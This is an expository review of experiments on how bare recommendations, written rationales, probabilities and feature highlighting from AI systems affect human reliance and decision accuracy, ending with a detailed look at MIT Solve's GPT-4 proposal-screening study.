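# Explained and unexplained AI advice: how its form changes expert decisions

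## The forms of AI advice and how reliance on them is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends a decision on a case and a person makes the final one. For example, a radiologist reads a scan next to the output of a detection program, a loan officer opens an application that a model has already marked "reject", or a foundation's reviewer reads a grant proposal after a language model has screened it. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) calls this person the human-in-the-loop and defines the role by the power to override the recommendation.

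The usual argument for keeping a person involved is that AI systems make mistakes and the person will catch some of them. How many they catch may depend on whether the system gives them a single word, a word with a paragraph of reasons, or a number. Researchers have run many experiments on these formats, and the results often seem to conflict, partly because studies use terms loosely and measure reliance in different ways.

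### One proposal, four kinds of advice

Suppose a foundation receives a proposal for cheap sensors that monitor village wells. The reviewer must either advance it to the next round or reject it, and the AI system's output favours rejection. That output could take any of these forms:

| Form of advice | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | "Fail." |
| Narrative rationale | "Fail. The team has a prototype but reports no field test, and the budget omits the cost of replacing sensors after the first year." |
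| Probability advice | "Probability that this proposal meets the criteria: 22%." |
| Feature highlighting | "Fail", with "laboratory prototype" and "partner to be confirmed" in red and "district water board" in green |

A bare recommendation is a verdict without reasons. A narrative rationale is a written justification that accompanies the verdict, and a language model now usually writes it.

Probability advice is a number, and the number can mean different things. The 22% above is the chance of an outcome, that the proposal meets the criteria. A system could instead print "Fail (78% confident)", which is a claim about its own chance of being right. The bare 22% also leaves more work to the reviewer, who has to decide how low is too low. A foundation with money to spare might advance anything above 15%. (Whether a stated 22% deserves to be taken at face value is a matter of calibration, which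 has its own measures and comes later.)

Feature highlighting marks the parts of the input that most influenced the model's output. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used LIME, a common technique for this. LIME varies the input (for instance, by deleting words), records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple weighted formula to those changes. The interface then colours each word according to its weight.

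The term "explanation" also covers other kinds of information. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 121 people to decide on loan applications. Some saw only a recommendation, and some also saw how much weight the model gave to each of six features of a loan. The rest saw the expected financial result of lending and of not lending. The last two groups both received "explained" advice, but their explanations had almost nothing in common. A claim that explanations help or harm is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the kind of explanation.

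### Two meanings of "black box"

Writers on this subject use "black box" in two senses. In some screening research, including the experiment at the open-innovation programme MIT Solve, black-box advice means that the reviewer gets a recommendation without reasons. In machine learning, a black-box model is one whose internal workings people cannot readily follow. Jakubik and colleagues have this sense in mind when they describe explanation methods as a remedy for opaque algorithms.

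Whether a model is transparent is separate from whether its advice comes with an explanation. A three-rule checklist is transparent to the person who programmed it, but if the screen displays only "Fail", the reviewer has received black-box advice. A large language model can print four paragraphs of reasons and still be opaque, even to the engineers who trained it.

### Where a written rationale comes from

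A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word from the text so far. If someone asks it for a verdict on a proposal and then for reasons, it predicts the reasons from text that already includes the verdict, such as "Fail". If it writes the reasons first, they can influence the verdict, but other things in the proposal may also influence it without appearing in the reasons.

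An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the output. A justification is an argument that the output is right. A rationale can be an excellent justification without being faithful, and the way a language model generates text doesn't guarantee that it will be both.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) provides an unusually clear case of AI explanations designed to justify a given answer. Participants judged whether reviews were genuine or deceptive, and some of them read explanations written by ChatGPT. According to the methods appendix, the researchers' prompt gave ChatGPT the label and asked it to explain, in under 50 words, why the review was genuine or why it was deceptive. ChatGPT did not have to judge the review itself, and the same prompt with the opposite label would have asked for the opposite argument.

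In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that much of explainable AI is a process of persuasion, even when no language model is involved. The usual tool presents evidence for its own recommendation and against the alternatives. Miller caricatures it as a friend called Bluster, who always gives you what he thinks is the right answer, whether or not he is confident, and then explains why. Miller would prefer tools that present evidence for and against whatever option the person is considering.

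An unfaithful rationale can still be useful. "Reports no field test" is a claim about the proposal, which the reviewer can check by reading it. If the claim is true, it counts against the proposal, however the system reached its verdict. But the reviewer cannot infer from one good point that the system judged this proposal well, still less that it will judge the next one well. Highlighting is more closely tied to the model, because LIME computes the colours from the model's own responses, but it does so by fitting a simple formula to a complicated model, and the formula can misdescribe the model too. The quality of an explanation and the correctness of the verdict therefore vary separately. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure reliance, note that Morrison and colleagues extended the standard measures for this reason, to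 cover right predictions with wrong explanations and the reverse.

### Counting what people do with advice

Most of these researchers use "reliance" to mean behaviour, specifically whether a person follows the advice, whereas trust is an attitude. People sometimes follow an adviser they distrust because they see no better option, and sometimes reject advice from one they trust. Asking people how much they rely on a system is therefore a weak substitute for observing what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance correlated with following the advice at r = 0.425, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

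The simplest behavioural measure is the following rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the recommendation. On its own it mixes good following with bad, so the useful step is to compute it twice, once over the cases where the AI was right and once over those where it was wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance. Rejecting right advice is under-reliance. When a reviewer rejects a wrong recommendation and decides correctly, that is a productive override. (With only two options, every rejection of wrong advice is productive. With five possible diagnoses, a doctor can reject the wrong one and pick another wrong one.)

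Discrimination is the ability to tell right advice from wrong. A simple measure of it is the difference between how often someone follows right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Someone who follows 80% of right recommendations and 60% of wrong ones has some discrimination, while someone who follows 90% of each has none. Psychologists make the same distinction in signal detection theory, between how well an observer can tell a signal from noise and how readily the observer reports a signal.

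Researchers have not settled on a definition of "over-reliance". Schoeffer and colleagues use an aggregate measure, in which a person over-relies by following the AI more often than it is right, such as 85% of the time when the system is right 75% of the time. Jakubik and colleagues count how often people follow incorrect recommendations. Schemmer and colleagues count only cases in which the person first decided correctly and then switched to follow wrong advice. The same behaviour can therefore yield three different over-reliance figures, so anyone comparing papers has to check what each figure is a share of.

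From 729 search results, Raees and Papangelis selected 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Ten took what the review calls the traditional view, which considers only the advice and the final decision. Another ten used the measures of Schemmer and colleagues, which also consider what the person thought before seeing the advice. The remaining two used a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues that classifies the AI's influence as beneficial or detrimental.

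Definitions of over-reliance differ on the case where a reviewer wrongly thinks a proposal should fail, the AI wrongly outputs "Fail", and the reviewer rejects it. The traditional view counts this as over-reliance because the reviewer ended up agreeing with wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues exclude the case because nobody can tell whether the advice affected the decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adopts the same restriction, on the grounds that reliance cannot be inferred when the first decision already agrees with the advice.

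### What a first decision adds

To apply that restriction, researchers need to know the person's opinion before the advice arrives. In a sequential design the participant decides, sees the advice, and decides again. Schemmer and colleagues then keep the cases where the first decision and the advice differ, and compute two ratios. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person started out wrong and the advice was right:

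$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person then switched to the right answer}}{\text{all cases with a wrong first decision and right advice}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person started out right and the advice was wrong:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person then kept the right answer}}{\text{all cases with a right first decision and wrong advice}}$$

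RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1. A person who accepts all correct advice and rejects all incorrect advice scores 1 on each, while a person who accepts all advice scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR. Schemmer and colleagues call the pair the "appropriateness of reliance".

Some researchers reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for cases where a person with AI advice is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) uses it more loosely, for the chance that a person matches a correct prediction or departs from an incorrect one. In a two-option task, this is the same as decision accuracy. Suppose a reviewer is 70% accurate alone and 74% accurate with advice from a system that is 75% accurate. By the looser definition, 74% of the decisions show appropriate reliance. The reviewer does not meet the strict definition, because accepting every verdict from the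 system would have given 75% accuracy.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, both before and after seeing the AI's advice. One group got only a recommendation, and the other also got LIME highlighting. RAIR was 29.6% without highlighting and 38.9% with it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). RSR did not differ significantly, at 71.9% without highlighting and 69.5% with it. The researchers conclude that highlighting reduced under-reliance without just making people more compliant. They may be right, but each figure has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and an experiment this size could easily miss a modest fall in RSR. Neither group met the strict definition of appropriate reliance.

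The two ratios can also move in opposite directions, so a study that reports only RAIR can miss a decline in RSR. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR by between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with explanations based on features alone, but lowered RSR by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. The intervals are wide, but the pattern is what one would expect if examples made people more willing to switch to the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct.

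Schoeffer and colleagues point out two drawbacks of the sequential design. Many real decision-makers never record an independent opinion before they see the AI's output, and those who do may cling to it afterwards. They prefer to study the concurrent design, in which the case and the advice arrive together. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used a sequential design and 4 a concurrent one (some used both). The review also reports that 20 of the 22 studies recruited lay people or crowd workers, which is a more serious limitation for anyone interested in experts.

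### From following rates to accuracy

In a concurrent design there is no first decision, so RAIR and RSR are unavailable. The two following rates are still available, and for a decision with two options they determine accuracy completely. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy. Then:

**accuracy = *a* × (following rate when the AI is right) + (1 − *a*) × (1 − following rate when it is wrong)**

The first term counts right recommendations that the person accepted, and the second counts wrong ones that the person overrode. These are the only two ways to reach a correct decision. Schoeffer and colleagues base their whole analysis on this breakdown.

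An invented example shows what it implies. A foundation screens 200 proposals with a system that is right 75% of the time, so 150 recommendations are right and 50 are wrong. It tries two interfaces:

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Following rate when the AI is right | 80% (120 of 150) | 90% (135 of 150) |
| Following rate when the AI is wrong | 60% (30 of 50) | 90% (45 of 50) |
| Overall agreement with the AI | 75% | 90% |
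| Right recommendations rejected | 30 | 15 |
| Productive overrides | 20 | 5 |
| Correct decisions | 140 (70%) | 140 (70%) |

Going from A to B raises agreement from 75% to 90% but leaves accuracy at 70%, because the reviewers accept 15 more right recommendations and 15 more wrong ones. If the foundation measured only agreement, B would look like a big improvement, and if it measured only accuracy, the two interfaces would look the same. Either way, it would miss that reviewers using B no longer distinguish right advice from wrong at all.

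Reviewers using either interface also do worse than the AI alone, which would get 150 decisions right. Reviewers improve on the AI only if they correct more wrong recommendations than they reject right ones. Under A, they correct 20 wrong recommendations and reject 30 right ones, so they lower the score even if they have some ability to tell the two apart.

Now suppose a different change raises both following rates by the same amount, *d*. Accuracy gains *a* × *d* from the right recommendations and loses (1 − *a*) × *d* on the wrong ones, so the net change is:

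$$a d - (1-a)d = (2a-1)d$$

Adding 10 percentage points to each of interface A's rates gives 90% and 70%. With *a* = 75% the multiplier is 0.5, so accuracy rises by 5 points, from 70% to 75%. The gap between the rates is still 20 points. The reviewers are no better at spotting errors, and they catch fewer of them, 15 instead of 20. They are more accurate because they defer more often to a system that is usually right.

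A rise in accuracy alone is not evidence of better judgment. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that if a person cannot tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, their expected accuracy rises linearly with the share of recommendations they follow, and peaks at the AI's own accuracy when they follow all of them. In a short test, such a person can still beat the AI by luck. If the AI is right on 7 of 10 cases and the person follows 7 recommendations at random, this happens about 18% of the time.

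In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on advice that combines several kinds of data, written explanations seem to have led participants to follow right and wrong advice more often, by similar amounts. Adding explanations improved measured appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on following did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was not a significant difference either. The paper warns against reading the gain in appropriate reliance as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

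The multiplier (2*a* − 1) matters for reading experiments because researchers often choose *a* themselves. They oversample the system's errors to get enough wrong advice to study how people respond to it. The hotel-review model of Schemmer and colleagues was 86% accurate, but participants saw a selection on which it was right half the time. That made the multiplier zero, so an equal rise in both following rates could not have changed accuracy. At 86%, a rise of 10 points in both rates would have added about 7 points. The loan model of Jakubik and colleagues was 85% accurate, but participants saw cases on which it was right two times out of three, which cut the multiplier from 0.70 to 0.33. The accuracy figures from such experiments therefore don't transfer directly to a workplace. It is better to carry over the two following rates, though they may also change once people notice how often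 the system is wrong.

Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally, though in screening some usually matter more than others. A weak proposal that advances (a false positive) will probably get another look in the next round, but a strong proposal that the reviewer rejects (a false negative) is usually gone for good. Measuring how often reviewers follow "pass" and "fail" recommendations separately addresses this problem. If a new interface makes reviewers more willing to accept wrong "fail" verdicts, each additional error rejects a good proposal, yet overall accuracy can stay the same.

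## The argument that reasons improve decisions, premise by premise

A foundation that worries about rejecting good proposals might have its AI system give reasons with every verdict, in the hope that reviewers will notice when the reasons are bad. That hope depends on four premises:

1. The rationale carries information about whether the verdict is right.
2. The reader can check it.
3. The reader does check it.
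4. The check moves the decision the right way.

The argument needs all four premises, and some errors escape at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 50 wrong recommendations come with a rationale that contains some sign of the mistake. A reviewer could detect the sign in 20 of those, looks for it in 10, and overrides 8. No single step fails badly, but the rationales have helped the reviewer catch only 8 of the 50 errors.

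Most experiments measure only the final decision. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions of people who had AI advice. That average doesn't show which premise failed, or whether the same one failed in every experiment.

### The rationale carries information about whether the verdict is right

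People who are wrong often explain themselves badly. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites research on human conversation in which hesitation and hedging help listeners judge how reliable an explanation is. Wrong explanations from language models sometimes contain signs of error too, such as contradictions. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), people in a large controlled experiment over-relied less when a wrong explanation contained inconsistencies.

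Bayes' rule gives a precise version of the premise. Let *r* be whatever the reader notices in the rationale. Then:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid r)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid r)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(r\mid\text{right})}{P(r\mid\text{wrong})}$$

If *r* is equally common with right and wrong verdicts, the last fraction is 1, and the rationale should not change the reader's opinion of the verdict.

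Khanna and colleagues think this is roughly the situation with language models. A model bases its reasons on its own reading of the case, so its explanation of a wrong diagnosis can be as fluent as its explanation of a right one. Their mathematical model assumes that explanations for right and wrong recommendations are, on average, of equal perceived quality. But two explanations can seem equally persuasive at a glance and still differ in how many of their claims are true, so a reader who checks the claims can tell them apart even when a reader who judges by fluency can't.

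Guo and colleagues raise a more general objection, which applies even to honest and accurate explanations. They prove that when a program computes an explanation from the case and the prediction, an ideal reader who has seen both gains nothing from it, because it only reworks information the reader already has.

Guo and colleagues themselves reply that real readers are not ideal. A reviewer on the thirtieth proposal of the day may not have noticed that the budget omits replacement sensors, and would then learn this from a rationale that mentions it. The proof also assumes that the reader has access to everything the system used. If the system consulted a database of earlier grants that the reviewer can't see, its reasons could inform even an ideal reader.

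Whether a rationale is informative depends on what the reader has missed. Guo and colleagues illustrate this by reanalysing an experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. Most of the explanations added almost no information to what participants' own judgments already captured, and providing them changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

### The reader can check it

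*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they make the AI's answer easier to verify. Here, "help" means complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together perform better than either alone.

Fok and Weld's central example is a maze. The AI is asked whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and it answers "yes". Without an explanation, the person must either trust the answer or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare the drawn path to a certificate for an NP-complete problem, a type of computer science problem whose solutions are quick to check but, as far as anyone knows, slow to find. For example, deciding whether three colours are enough to colour a network so that no two connected points match may take a very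 long search, but a finished colouring can be checked by looking at each connection once.

Now suppose the AI rejects the proposal for well sensors because it "lacks quality". To check that, the reviewer has to read the proposal and judge its quality, which was the job in the first place. A more specific reason falls somewhere between this and the maze:

| Explanation | How to check it | If the check succeeds | If the check fails |
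|---|---|---|---|
| A path drawn through a maze | Trace it and look for walls | An exit exists, so "yes" is right | This path is useless, but another may exist |
| "Reports no field test" | Search the proposal for a field test | The claim is true, but it may not justify rejection | The claim is false, but the proposal may still deserve rejection |
| "Lacks quality" | Read and judge the whole proposal | The reviewer agrees with the system | The reviewer disagrees with the system |

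Fok and Weld connect this to older research by Laughlin and Adamopoulos on how groups solve problems. On an "intellective" task, such as a mathematical puzzle, someone who has the answer can show others that it is correct. A "judgmental" task, such as rating a proposal, has no demonstrably correct answer, so two experienced reviewers can agree on every fact in the proposal and still disagree about its quality.

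To support their theory, Fok and Weld list 29 decision tasks from published experiments. In their view, the explanations enabled verification in only five, and all five produced complementary performance. Three of the other 24 also did, but people in those experiments achieved it with just a recommendation and a confidence score too. The split is clean, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations enabled verification after the results were published, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

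They also give two reasons why checking an explanation often doesn't show whether the answer is right. An AI system can give a credible reason for a wrong answer, and a reader who spots a bad reason may reject an answer that is correct.

One reply is that verification can be partial. Fok and Weld themselves expect that a path covering 90% of the route would still save enough effort to be useful. Similarly, a system could replace "lacks quality" with three specific complaints and leave the reviewer to weigh them. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) provides some evidence that such material saves work. People in the study checked AI-generated answers more efficiently, and no less accurately, when they had either retrieved passages or a language model's explanation.

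This doesn't solve the problem for comparative judgments. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits and ask which is nearest. Showing someone a path to the recommended exit doesn't help much, because they still have to find paths to the other two and compare all three. A foundation that can fund 10 of 200 proposals faces a similar problem. Its reviewer can confirm every complaint about the well sensors without learning whether the other proposals are worse.

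Guo and colleagues reject the claim that explanations must be verifiable to help. A general warning that the system is unreliable, for example, wouldn't help people verify its advice in a particular case, but it could prompt them to make better use of what they know. They also reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment on deceptive hotel reviews, which appears among Fok and Weld's failures. Compared with no explanation, LIME highlighting raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points and highlighting random words raised it by about 7, with heavily overlapping confidence intervals. Random highlights give no clue to whether a review is genuine, so much of the benefit may have come from something else, such as closer reading or greater willingness to follow the AI. The reanalysis is good evidence that accuracy can rise without verification, but it does not refute Fok and Weld's narrower claim about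 complementary performance.

### The reader does check it

Several early experiments found that explanations left over-reliance unchanged or made it worse, and some researchers attributed this to cognitive bias. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed instead that people weigh effort against the benefits. Accepting the AI's answer takes no effort, while doing the task alone or using an explanation to verify the answer takes some. On this account, people use an explanation to verify only when it saves enough effort or when being right is worth enough to them. If reading the explanation takes about as long as doing the task, it gives them no new reason to check.

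To test this, they recruited people online to solve mazes with a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, one of them correct, and the AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. Whenever its suggestion was wrong, the path in the explanation went through a wall. They measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

In the first study, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggested exit, and half also saw a highlighted path. The highlighting had no detectable effect on over-reliance in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares, but it reduced over-reliance in 50 × 50 mazes, which take much longer to solve by hand. Another 170 people got the path in words ("left, left, up, right, down..."). In the two larger sizes, they over-relied more than people with highlighted paths, and an exploratory analysis found no difference between them and people with no explanation.

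Vasconcelos and colleagues also made the AI's mistakes easier to see by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell to 0%, although only 15 people saw this version. In another study, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer, and over-relied less when the bonus was higher. A final study of 76 people estimated how much money an explanation was worth to them. It was worth more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to follow.

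These results are good evidence that how much people check depends on effort and reward. They offer less support for narrative rationales. The written path was the closest thing to one, and it didn't help, though a long list of turns is probably harder to use than a paragraph of reasons. The mazes also guaranteed the first two premises, because every wrong answer involved a wall that people could find, whereas a wrong "Fail" on a proposal may come with reasons that are all true.

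Studies of less artificial tasks suggest that people often skip the check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites earlier experiments in which few people inspected the evidence behind the sources they were offered. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a finding that explanations and sources can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), researchers tracked the eyes of people evaluating shift plans. When explanations were on the screen, participants spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the plan, but their acceptance of the AI's advice did not change significantly. The researchers suspect that participants read the explanation instead of checking the plan.

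In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), how much attention people paid to an explanation depended on how surprising it was. This may help them catch a bad rationale that looks odd, but they may read one that looks normal least carefully, when they most need to check it. Time pressure adds to the problem. According to *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026), it increases compliance with AI suggestions regardless of the quality of the explanation.

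### Declining a free explanation

The bonus in the maze study rewarded correct answers, so it gave people a reason to look for mistakes. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied a kind of bonus that can discourage people from looking. Participants in the experiment acted as loan officers for a private US lender and made decisions about real $10,000 loans.

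The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes the main task as dividing a loan between two unemployed borrowers, one of whom the AI rated low risk and the other high risk. Many participants could choose whether to see an explanation of the rating, and some could also choose whether to see the rating itself. In the preregistration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, Chan (2025) planned to recruit 2,500 participants from the online platform Prolific and split them evenly between two pay schemes. One scheme paid a fixed bonus, and the other paid a bonus that depended on repayment of the loan. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, another summary of the research, puts the fixed bonus at $0.50 and the repayment bonus at $1.00.

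About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to ask for the prediction and less likely to ask for the explanation. According to Altiorem, they avoided explanations 8.8 percentage points more often. The institute reports a difference of about 10 points in a condition that drew attention to auditing the AI for fairness.

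Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. An explanation could reveal that the AI had marked a borrower down for race or gender, and a participant who knew this would find it harder to take the profitable option with a clear conscience. Two results support this interpretation. When Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, the gap between the pay schemes almost disappeared. And when explanations showed that race and gender had raised the risk rating, participants became 7.4 points more likely to shift towards an equal allocation, according to Altiorem.

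A second experiment found a less strategic reason for passing up explanations. Participants considered a loan that the AI had rated "high risk", possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years, and said what they would pay to learn whether that gap was the cause. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent the time earning a professional certificate. The average amount they would pay fell by 25.6%, even though the explanation should have become more valuable, since they now had good reason to distrust the rating if the gap had caused it. The amount rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan walked them through this reasoning.

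The participants were not professional loan officers, and the reasons for rejecting a well-sensor proposal will rarely be as uncomfortable as evidence of racial bias. The moral part of the result therefore may not apply to most screening. The second experiment is more worrying for experts, who are useful largely because they know things the AI doesn't. If they don't see how an explanation would combine with that knowledge, they may ignore it even when it would reveal nothing uncomfortable.

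A defender of explained advice can answer that these problems can all be fixed. People checked more when Vasconcelos and colleagues made checking easier or paid for accuracy, and demand for explanations rose when Chan taught people what they were for. In an article that Infobae carried in Spanish, Chan argues that organisations can't leave the use of explanations entirely to individual choice when incentives favour deliberate blindness. Interfaces that prompt checking are one way to act on this. But a defender who relies on such measures concedes that supplying reasons is not enough to make people examine them.

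### The check moves the decision the right way

This premise held almost automatically in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes, because a suggested path that went through a wall meant that the suggested exit was wrong. People who noticed the wall could safely reject that exit.

Errors in a rationale for a proposal are harder to interpret. Suppose that among the foundation's 200 recommendations, 150 right and 50 wrong, the rationale contains a false claim in 15 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. False claims are then twice as common in wrong recommendations (20% against 10%), so finding one is evidence of a mistake. But 15 of the 25 flawed rationales accompany a correct recommendation, so a reviewer who overrides the AI after every false claim will lose 15 correct decisions to gain 10. It is more sensible to set the rationale aside and judge the proposal afresh, but this takes time that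 the explanation was supposed to save.

A reader who verifies three facts in a rationale and finds no errors should also become only slightly more confident in the verdict. Of the 175 rationales with no false claims, 135 (77%) accompany a correct verdict, compared with 75% before any checking.

Khanna and colleagues found what looks like such an overreaction. They gave 257 medical students 15 prescription problems each. For each problem, the students divided 100 percentage points among five possible medications, saw advice from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. Some got only the recommendation, while others also got medical reasoning. Accuracy here means the points a student put on the correct medication.

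Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Since the AI was right about 73% of the time, the average effect was:

$$0.73 \times 6.3 - 0.27 \times 4.9 \approx 3.3 \text{ percentage points}$$

The students who saw explanations revised their beliefs as if the AI were 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. They gave right advice more weight than wrong advice, but gave both more weight than the AI's record justified. Explanations also increased the size of their revisions more when the advice was wrong.

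A hospital might reasonably accept a 3.3-point improvement whatever its source. But the argument for reasons depends on people catching errors, and here the explanations made errors more damaging. The final point allocations don't show which premise failed. Khanna and colleagues blame the equal persuasiveness of right and wrong explanations, but the cost-benefit account would also fit, since checking a paragraph of pharmacology may take a student about as much effort as solving the problem.

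The form of the supporting material also seems to matter. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, a language model's explanation that recommended a decision increased reliance on the AI and led people to miss errors, whereas retrieved passages without a recommendation reduced reliance. The researchers speculate that people may simply have preferred to reject answers they could not fully validate, so the result may not mean that evidence works better without a recommendation.

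### What would count against each premise

Researchers could test whether rationales carry information by collecting an AI system's rationales for verdicts already known to be right or wrong. They would give two groups of equally careful readers the cases and verdicts, with plenty of time to study them, but give only one group the rationales. If that group is no better at telling which verdicts are right, the rationales add nothing for readers like them. The readers should resemble the intended users, because reasons that are redundant for a specialist may be new to a novice.

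Whether reasons are checkable can be tested partly by timing experts as they judge the same kind of case alone, with a bare recommendation, and with a rationale. The premise is doubtful if judging the AI's answer accurately takes as long with the rationale as without it. Faster judgments that miss more errors would not support the premise.

Researchers could test directly whether reviewers check explanations by planting a false claim in one. The claim should be one that a ten-second look at the proposal would disprove, and researchers would record who opens the relevant page and who reports the problem. If most reviewers do neither under their normal workload and pay, they are not checking, even if they say the explanations are useful.

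Testing the last premise requires data on what reviewers do after checking a rationale. Researchers would need to separate cases where a reviewer verified the rationale from cases where the reviewer only read it, then compare how often reviewers followed right and wrong advice in the verified cases. The results would count against the premise if verification raised both rates equally, or if reviewers who found a flaw rejected as many right verdicts as wrong ones.

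## The MIT Solve experiment: screening proposals with and without AI reasons

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social ventures, has much the same problem as the foundation with the well sensors. More than 2,200 teams applied to its 2024 challenges, and its staff usually reject about half of all applications before outside judges read the rest. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had people screen real applications with no advice, with a bare recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with the recommendation and a narrative rationale. The researchers have revised their account several times since 2024, and the versions differ on whether advice with reasons is better than no advice.

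### Who screened what

Between April and June 2024, 228 people screened 48 applications drawn at random from 531 entries to a challenge on health equity. The screeners were 20 members of MIT Solve's staff, 52 of its reviewers and affiliates, 113 business undergraduates at the University of Washington, and 43 people from the Aspire Leaders Program, which serves low-income students and recent graduates who are the first in their families to attend college. The researchers count the staff, reviewers and affiliates as experts and everyone else as "community screeners". These experts probably know MIT Solve's standards but don't necessarily know much about health care.

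MIT Solve rejects an application that fails any of five criteria:

1. Is the application complete, appropriate and intelligible?
2. Has the venture at least reached the prototype stage?
3. Does it address the challenge question?
4. Does it depend on technology?
5. Is it good enough that an outside reviewer should spend time reading it?

MIT Solve's screeners described criteria 2, 3 and 4 as objective and criteria 1 and 5 as matters of opinion, and the researchers adopted that division. The division is rough, since anyone can check that an application in Spanish fails criterion 1, while criterion 4 requires judging whether the venture would still work without its technology, which people could argue about at length.

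Each person worked under two of the three conditions, in random order, and screened 5 to 15 applications under each. This produced 3,002 decisions, with a little over 20 screeners per application in each condition. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for every application. Participants received $15 to $20 or course credit regardless of accuracy, without the kind of bonus for correct answers that made people check more carefully in the maze experiments.

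Everyone could read the full application and open a tab with an AI-generated summary of it. People in the "human-only" condition therefore saw no AI verdict, but some may have judged the summary instead of the application. This doesn't bias the comparison between bare and explained advice, because both groups had the same tab, but it means the human-only results don't measure screening without AI.

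Participants saw the advice together with the application, so RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated. The unaided condition partly makes up for this because, with random assignment, it shows what similar people decided about the same applications without an AI verdict.

### From percentages to verdicts

The researchers wrote one prompt for each criterion and ran all five on each application, 240 prompts in total. A prompt contained the criterion, a description of the challenge, and one passing and one failing example from the previous year. GPT-4 had to reason step by step, then give a percentage for the chance that the application met the criterion, then state its confidence in that judgment. (In the prompt's printed template, the slot for the passing example reads "filtered out" and the slot for the failing one "filtered in". This is presumably a slip in the appendix. If the real prompts had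 the examples the wrong way round, GPT-4 was learning from mislabelled cases.)

An application needed a score of at least 75% on every criterion to get a "pass". The researchers chose that cutoff because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the entries. Of the 48 applications, 20 passed. The researchers call the cutoff somewhat arbitrary and warn that the scores are not true probabilities.

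Even with perfectly accurate scores, this rule would produce some odd results. Suppose GPT-4 gives one application 80% on all five criteria, and another 100% on four and 70% on the fifth. The rule passes the first and fails the second. But if the scores were real probabilities and the criteria were independent, the first would have only a 33% chance of meeting all five (0.8⁵), while the second would have a 70% chance.

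The prompt was also strict, instructing GPT-4 to pass only proposals that clearly met the criterion. A "fail" in this experiment therefore means something like "not clearly good enough", and when experts disagree with it, the cutoff and the instructions may be part of the reason.

The screeners probably did not see the percentages. Lane and colleagues describe the bare condition as pass/fail recommendations on each criterion, and the narrative condition as the same recommendations plus a rationale. Their interview questions cover the tool's features, including the pass/fail decision, the rationale and the summary, but mention no score. The doubt comes from the wording of the abstracts. The one for the 2024 conference paper *The Narrative AI Advantage?* contains the phrase "probabilistic rationale", which could mean a rationale that includes a probability. It could equally refer to the way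 language models generate text, which the working paper also describes as probabilistic. If screeners in the narrative condition did see percentages, the experiment compared bare advice with advice that included both reasons and probabilities.

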